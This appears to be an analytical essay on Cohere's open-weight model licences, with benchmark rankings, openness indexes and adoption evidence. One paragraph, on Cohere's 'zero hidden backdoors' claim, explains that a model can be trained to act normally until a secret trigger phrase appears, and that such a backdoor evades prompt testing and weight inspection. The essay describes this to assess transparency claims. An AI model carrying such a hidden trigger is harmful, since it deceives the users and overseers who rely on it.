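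For companies that want only to experiment, the problem is working out what they may do. VentureBeat suggested that businesses could use Aya Vision for internal research, prototypes and benchmarking. Some of that may be allowed, but the use policy specifically forbids generating data to benchmark commercial products, so a company that followed the advice could easily break the licence.

### Aya and the speakers of smaller languages

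Aya's purpose makes the restriction harder to defend. About 3,000 volunteers from 119 countries helped build the project, including a large multilingual dataset of instructions and answers. Willison noted in February 2024 that the lab had released Aya 101 and its training data under Apache 2.0. Anyone may therefore use the data commercially, and the later licences didn't change that.

Cohere For AI then trained Aya 23 partly on the Aya data and released it for non-commercial use only. Apache 2.0 allows this, and Cohere had paid for the base model. But the result is unequal, because Cohere can sell products that draw on the volunteers' work, while a volunteer needs Cohere's permission to sell an app built on Aya 23. Contributors who joined to advance research have lost little and may not object, but those who hoped for commercial products in their own language have more reason to be disappointed.

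The restriction matters most for Tiny Aya. BetaKit's *From Amharic to Zulu* reported that Cohere designed it for local devices, classrooms, community labs and regions without large-scale infrastructure. The model covers about 70 languages, including Hausa, Igbo, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. A teacher or a volunteer group can use it freely. But if two people in Dakar wanted to sell farmers a Wolof question-answering app for a dollar a month, they would need a commercial licence. With 400 customers, their revenue would be $400 a month, which might not cover a lawyer to read the contract. Large companies have little reason to serve small markets, so small local firms may be the most likely to build such products.

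Command A+ is free for commercial use, but it is unlikely to help them. It supports only 48 languages, and Cohere highlighted the official EU languages, Japanese, Arabic and Hindi. It also needs at least one or two expensive data-centre chips, which a small firm can't afford. Tiny Aya runs on a laptop, but its licence doesn't allow commercial use.

The best reply is that non-commercial weights are much better than none, but that doesn't explain why the Dakar firm should have to negotiate. Linguists can study how the model handles Yoruba, students can fine-tune it, and charities can give away tools they build with it. A firm can also train a different model on the Aya data without asking anyone. These benefits are real and are probably most of what a research lab can be expected to provide.

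### Whether data matters more than the licence

Some advocates of openness think this debate focuses too much on licences. Mark Dingemanse, a linguist who studies openness in AI, wrote in an Open Source Initiative forum discussion, *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, that meaningful openness depends more on the training data and source code than on the licence of "a single derivative component", meaning the weights.

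Dingemanse compared two developers. Mistral released weights under Apache 2.0 without the data or code behind them, so outsiders could use the models but not properly study how they were made. BigScience, a research collaboration, published its code, data collection and training methods, but put its weights under a licence that forbids certain uses. Dingemanse thought BigScience had done more for openness, because anyone with enough computing power could repeat its work and train their own model, while Mistral was getting credit for releasing the component that is hardest to understand. He accepted that BigScience's restrictions limited the freedom to use the model and might disqualify it as open source.

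Liesenfeld and Dingemanse turned this view into a method in *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024), which assesses a model on 14 dimensions, from training datasets to documentation. They prefer degrees of openness to a yes-or-no test partly because a law that depends on one definition of a licence gives companies a "single pressure point" to lobby against. OpenForum Europe's *OFE statement on the release of OSI Open Source AI Definition 1.0* takes the opposite view, that open source "is not a gradient, it is a binary", because people either have the four freedoms or they don't.

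Degrees of openness are useful for comparing what two developers have disclosed. But a start-up that wants to know whether it may sell its app needs a yes or a no, and excellent documentation won't help if the licence forbids the sale.

Command A+ is a good test of Dingemanse's argument because its licence is very permissive. In the launch announcement, Cohere called the model open source and promised "full transparency into model behavior" and "zero hidden backdoors", but did not mention the training data. For an earlier model, Command A Reasoning, the OSAI Index found no information about data sources and no training code. If Cohere has disclosed as little about Command A+, the model fails the Open Source AI Definition despite its licence.

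The promise of transparency is also too strong. A customer with the weights can examine the model far more closely than through an API, but the weights don't reveal what data the model was trained on or why it gives a particular answer. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) argues more generally that weights alone don't ensure transparency, reproducibility or accountability.

Cohere's claim about backdoors depends on what it means by the word. If a backdoor is a hidden channel to the customer's data, running the model on a machine with no network connection prevents this. But a developer can also train a model to behave normally until a prompt contains a secret phrase. A customer could test a million prompts without finding the phrase, and inspecting the model's billions of weights wouldn't make it obvious. Inspecting the training data would help, though it might not be conclusive.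 There is no reason to suspect Cohere of doing this, but releasing the weights doesn't prove that it hasn't.

Training data is harder to publish than weights. *If open source is to win* points to unclear copyright and differing national laws, which make developers reluctant to share what they trained on. The Open Source AI Definition allows for this by accepting a full description of data that can't be shared. *Reimagining Open Source* gives two examples of developers that have released more than this: the Allen Institute for AI, which has released fully open models, and an MIT health research group, whose Boltz-1 model came with its training data and matched the state of the art.

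Most users may not care whether a release includes its training data and code. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. Its members often discussed the lack of data and code in many "open" releases, but recognised that they could never afford to retrain a large model, so the full training pipeline had little practical value for most of them. They wanted a useful model under their own control. Hobbyists on one forum don't represent scientists or regulators, who have more use for training data, but they are a large part of the audience for downloadable weights.

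The dispute depends on whether openness means the freedom to use a model, the ability to inspect it, or both. If it means freedom to use, Cohere's non-commercial models aren't open and Command A+ is. If it means the ability to inspect, the 2026 licence change made little difference, since researchers could already download Command R, and the Aya 23 paper describes its fine-tuning data in some detail. The Open Source Initiative requires both, and the AI Act does something similar. It bases its exemption on the licence and the public availability of the weights and basic information about the model, but it requires a summary of the training data from all providers, including exempt ones, because, as the European Commission notes, an open licence may reveal little about the data.

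Training data and permission to use the weights are both worth having, but most complaints about Cohere have been about use. The users who asked for Apache 2.0 or MIT, and the small business that wrote to Cohere twice, wanted permission to build things, which training data would not have given them.

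## Where the models rank, and whether the licence matters

Cohere's models have done well in some rankings and badly in others, partly because the rankings measure different things. Most openness indexes score a model's licence, but capability tests do not. The licence probably affects adoption, but it is hard to tell how much.

### Capability

A benchmark scores a model's answers to a set of tasks, so the licence does not affect the result. Even so, Cohere's restricted models have tended to rank higher against their rivals than its permissive models have against theirs.

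Cohere's best result came in April 2024, when Command R+ ranked sixth overall on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Willison noted that the model had beaten one version of GPT-4 and was the highest-ranked model that wasn't proprietary. A year later, Command A was third among open models on the same leaderboard, behind DeepSeek and Google's Gemma, according to XAGI Labs' newsletter summary, *Cohere's Command A claims #3 open model spot (after DeepSeek and Gemma)*. Cohere released both models under non-commercial licences.

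Aya 101 had a permissive licence but was much weaker than its successor, Aya 23. Aryabumi and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers from Aya 101 and the 8B version of Aya 23 in ten languages. Aya 23 won 82.4% of the comparisons, tied 3.3% and lost 14.3%, although Aya 101 is the larger model. The Aya 23 models were also 6.6 times as accurate on a multilingual maths test. The researchers were judging their own work, and GPT-4 may have been biased, but neither seems likely to explain such a large margin.

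The Apache licence probably didn't hold Aya 101 back. Both models used training data filtered for commercial use, and the main difference was Aya 101's outdated base model. The comparison covers only languages that Aya 23 supports. Aya 101 was probably still the better choice for speakers of Yoruba or Khmer, which Aya 23 dropped.

Command A+ was a big improvement on its predecessor. VentureBeat reported these results from Cohere's launch:

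| Benchmark | What it tests | Predecessor | Command A+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench Telecom | Solving simulated customers' phone and internet problems | 37% | 85% |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | Difficult programming and system tasks on a command line | 3% | 25% |
| AIME 25 | Competition mathematics | 57% | 90% |

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, tested Command A+ before its release and also measured about 25% on Terminal-Bench Hard. Its *Cohere launches open weights model Command A+* (2026) reports a score of 37 on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one score. That is about level with Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Command A+ was fast, but weaker than similar models at science and coding.

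Command A+ also came first for how rarely it made things up, which matters to businesses. On a test of factual knowledge, it got only 9% of the questions right, but it declined to answer 86% of the rest. Out of 100 questions, that means about 9 correct answers, 13 wrong ones and 78 refusals. Artificial Analysis subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which gives a score of −4. A model like this might suit a bank that supplies its own documents, but it would not suit someone who wants a general reference tool.

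In October 2026 Artificial Analysis introduced a harder version of its index, based mostly on private test data. Command A+ scores 6 on this version. Its earlier 37 was on a different scale, so the drop doesn't mean the model has got worse, and scores can be compared only within one version. The scores below are from November 2026 and come from two Artificial Analysis pages, *Vergleich von Modellen mit offenen Gewichten* and *Cohere*.

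| Open-weight model | Developer | Parameters | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 552B | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 753B | 32 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | 1.1 trillion | 26 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba | 27B | 20 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | 120B | 14 |
| Command A+ | Cohere | 218B | 6 |
| North Mini Code | Cohere | 30B | 3 |

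The median for open models with more than 150B parameters is 23, so Command A+ is near the bottom of its class. In May, VentureBeat had already placed it behind DeepSeek, Z.ai and MiniMax on coding and general capability, but suggested the comparison was unfair because Cohere designed the model to run on little hardware. That defence is weaker now that Qwen3.8 27B scores 14 points higher with an eighth of the parameters. Command A+ is still fast. Artificial Analysis found that it takes 3.5 minutes per task on the index, compared with a median of 13.5 for large open models.

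North Mini Code looked better when it came out. Artificial Analysis' *Cohere just released North Mini Code* (2026) gave it 27.6 on the old scale, slightly above OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, and found it competitive at coding for its size. Artificial Analysis lists no score on the new index for Command A or Tiny Aya.

The best open models are far ahead of Cohere's and only a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by this measure, and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 177. Epoch AI, a research group with its own capability index, put the average gap since January at four months.

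Raschka starts counting when the weights become public, whatever the licence. A non-commercial model could therefore narrow the measured gap without giving businesses anything they could use for free. A company choosing a model to build on would find it more useful to know the gap between closed models and those whose weights it may use commercially.

### Openness

The European Open Source AI Index (OSAI Index) grades a model as open, partly open or closed on each of 14 criteria. Five concern the availability of data, weights and code, six concern documentation, and three concern access. Its Command A entry, from September 2025, covers Command A Reasoning. Its Command-R entry, from August 2025, covers both Command R and the 35B version of Aya 23, which Cohere For AI built from Command R.

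| Criterion | Command R with Aya 23 | Command A |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's data | A name and a size (200 GB), but no documentation | No information found |
| Final model's data | Public Aya collection, 513 million examples | No information found |
| Base model's weights | Not released | Not released |
| Final model's weights | Downloadable | Downloadable after accepting the licence |
| Training code | None | None |
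| Code documentation | None | None |
| Hardware and architecture | Sparse | Sparse |
| Preprint | None found | None found |
| Peer-reviewed paper | None found | None found |
| Model card | Partial, nothing on training data | Partial, nothing on training data |
| Datasheet for the training data | None | None |
| Packaged release | On Ollama, a tool for running models locally | On Ollama |
| API | Only after signing up | Only after signing up |
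| Licence | CC BY-NC, use policy | CC BY-NC, use policy |

The two entries are almost identical except in the second row. Anyone can examine much of the data used to fine-tune Command R into Aya 23, but the index's editors found nothing comparable for Command A. This suggests that Cohere's research lab was more open than the company mainly about fine-tuning data.

"None found" is wrong for the Aya 23 half of the first entry, because Aryabumi and colleagues published a preprint in May 2024 with the model's architecture, data sources and training settings. It is also out of date for Command A, because Cohere published a technical report on that model in April 2025. Correcting both entries would give neither model an advantage on this criterion. The Command A entry also names the wrong model, Command R+, as having no paper, so the editors probably copied the line from an older entry.

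The licence is only one of the 14 criteria. It is hard to meet because it requires approved open-source licences for the training data and code as well as the weights. Licensing Command A under Apache 2.0 would therefore improve its grade on that criterion without fully meeting it.

Artificial Analysis gives the licence more weight. Its *Openness Index* awards up to 18 points, 6 for availability and 12 for transparency about data and methods, and converts the total to a scale of 0 to 100. Open weights earn three points. A permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 also earns three, but one that bans commercial use earns none.

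A model like Command A therefore gets three points for availability, and one like Command A+ gets six. If nothing else differed, the change of licence would add about 17 points on the 100-point scale. A closed model with an ordinary API gets two points for availability, so releasing the weights for non-commercial use adds one point, and allowing commercial use adds three more.

The rubric scores non-commercial weights one point above API access. That gap seems about right for a start-up, which has to pay Cohere either way, but far too small for a researcher, who can do much more with the weights than with an API.

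A model with a perfect licence can score only 33 out of 100 if its developer discloses nothing about how it made the model. Artificial Analysis (2025) cited OpenAI's gpt-oss as an example of a model with Apache 2.0 weights but minimal other disclosure. The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo models score 89 because the institute also releases their data and code. Like Cohere, many developers of open weights are secretive about their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training data information required by the Open Source AI Definition.

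Cohere does much better on a narrower kind of openness that has nothing to do with licences. In an October 2026 audit, Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, checked how 23 model releases reported their multilingual training and testing. Each release could earn one point for each of these:

- stating how much of the training data was in each language
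- reporting results on any multilingual benchmark
- listing the languages tested
- naming a method for detecting contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test questions during training
- reporting the results of that check

The 15 open-weight releases averaged 2.47 points out of 5, and the 8 closed ones averaged 0.75. The researchers called the Aya family the "transparency exemplar", naming Aya 23, Aya Expanse and Tiny Aya, which all have non-commercial licences. They put Command R+ among the models with little published multilingual evidence, although it had the same licence. Tiny Aya and Command A were two of only four releases with multilingual safety tests.

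Cohere Labs gave the best explanation of which languages its Aya models covered and how well, but it didn't report whether the test questions were in their training data. Such contamination checks were reported only for Llama 3, Gemma and gpt-oss, so no Aya model can have scored more than 3 out of 5.

Uppadhyay and colleagues ran some of those checks themselves. They compared each model's performance on original test questions and on paraphrases, since a model that has memorised a question should do better on the original wording. Aya Expanse 32B doesn't seem unusually contaminated, although they flagged it in 7.8% of the combinations of benchmark and language that they tested, the highest rate of seven models. They tested it in only 28 languages on a translation benchmark that showed almost no contamination, and tested the other models in 204, so that benchmark lowered the other models'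 rates more. Without it, Aya Expanse's rate is about 9%, while Gemma 3 12B's is about 13%.

Some older Aya results deserve more caution. Aryabumi and colleagues described XStoryCloze, which tests whether a model can choose the right ending to a story, as completely unseen in Aya 23's training. But earlier studies collected by Uppadhyay and colleagues flagged the 8B model for contamination on that benchmark. Aryabumi's team may have kept the test out of the fine-tuning data without knowing that the base model had been trained on it. Aya 23's win rate against Aya 101 is safer because it came from a separate set of held-out prompts.

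### Adoption

A few developers dominate the use of open models. Interconnects, a newsletter by the researcher Nathan Lambert, calls adoption "brutally concentrated" because so many developers release open models. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), presented at Harvard in October 2026, includes a timeline of 18 key open-weight releases since 2023, none of them from Cohere.

The first model on the timeline was Meta's original LLaMA. Meta licensed it only for non-commercial research, but researchers still built a great deal on it. Although the timeline is one expert's list and doesn't measure use, LLaMA shows that a non-commercial model can be very influential if it is much better than anything else people can download. Cohere was briefly in a somewhat similar position in April 2024, though with more competition.

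The number of companies hosting a model is a more direct test of whether the licence matters, because hosts need commercial rights. Cohere's old policy protected it from rivals who would run its models more cheaply, so releasing Command A+ under Apache 2.0 should have attracted some of them. By November 2026 Artificial Analysis listed one API provider for Command A+, which appears to be Cohere itself. It listed two for Command A, which outside companies need Cohere's permission to host.

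The company's list of providers is not exhaustive, but it shows far more hosting offers for other models, with about 30 for GLM-5.3, 10 for Qwen3.8 27B and 9 for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The most likely explanation is quality, since Apache 2.0 lets hosts offer Command A+ but gives them no reason to choose a model that scores 6 over one that scores 20. Price may matter too. Artificial Analysis lists Command A+ at $0.00 on Cohere's API, compared with $2.50 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and $10 per million output tokens for Command A. No host can undercut Cohere if it charges nothing, but the zero might only mean that Cohere hasn't published a price.

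So far, Cohere doesn't seem to have lost much API business to rival hosts by changing the licence. That is good news for its finances but a little discouraging for its hopes of wide use. The licence may still have made a difference, because a bank that runs Command A+ on its own machines would not appear in any list of hosts.

Download counts on Hugging Face have the opposite problem. They include private users but count requests for files, not people. A system that fetches a model every night can add hundreds of downloads, while a bank that serves a million customers from a single download adds one. The counts also don't show whether a use is commercial, which is what the licence restricts. They leave out a start-up that follows Command A's licence by paying for the API, but include one that downloads the model and breaks the licence.

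Even with perfect counts, comparing Cohere's permissive and restricted models wouldn't show how much the licence affects their popularity. Aya 101 came out eight months before Aya Expanse, so it has had longer to accumulate downloads and citations. It also covers far more languages, but is built on a much older base model. Any gap in popularity could therefore come from differences in age, language coverage or quality.

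Command A and Command A+ are no easier to compare. Command A+ is 14 months newer and almost twice as large, and unlike Command A, it accepts images and can reason through a problem before answering. The new licence and the planned merger with Aleph Alpha also brought its launch extra publicity. People must share their contact details before downloading Command A, according to Cohere Labs' *c4ai-command-a-03-2025*. This requirement may deter some people who would accept the licence, so its effect is easy to mistake for the licence's.

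Companies also choose licences with demand in mind. A developer has a reason to restrict a model that businesses will pay for, and to license it permissively if it is struggling for attention. Restricted models could therefore look more popular than permissive ones even if every restriction reduced use. Cohere fits this pattern. It restricted Command R+ when that was the leading open model, and released Command A+ under a permissive licence when stronger open models were available.

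A better test would be to change an existing model's licence and nothing else. Suppose Aya Expanse 32B and Aya Vision 32B each had 10,000 downloads a month, and Cohere moved only Aya Expanse to Apache 2.0. If Aya Expanse rose to 15,000 over six months while Aya Vision fell to 8,000, a reasonable estimate would be that the new licence had added about 7,000 downloads a month. Publicity about the change might explain some of the rise, so the later months would be more informative than the first. Cohere would lose little by trying this with a model as old as Aya Expanse.
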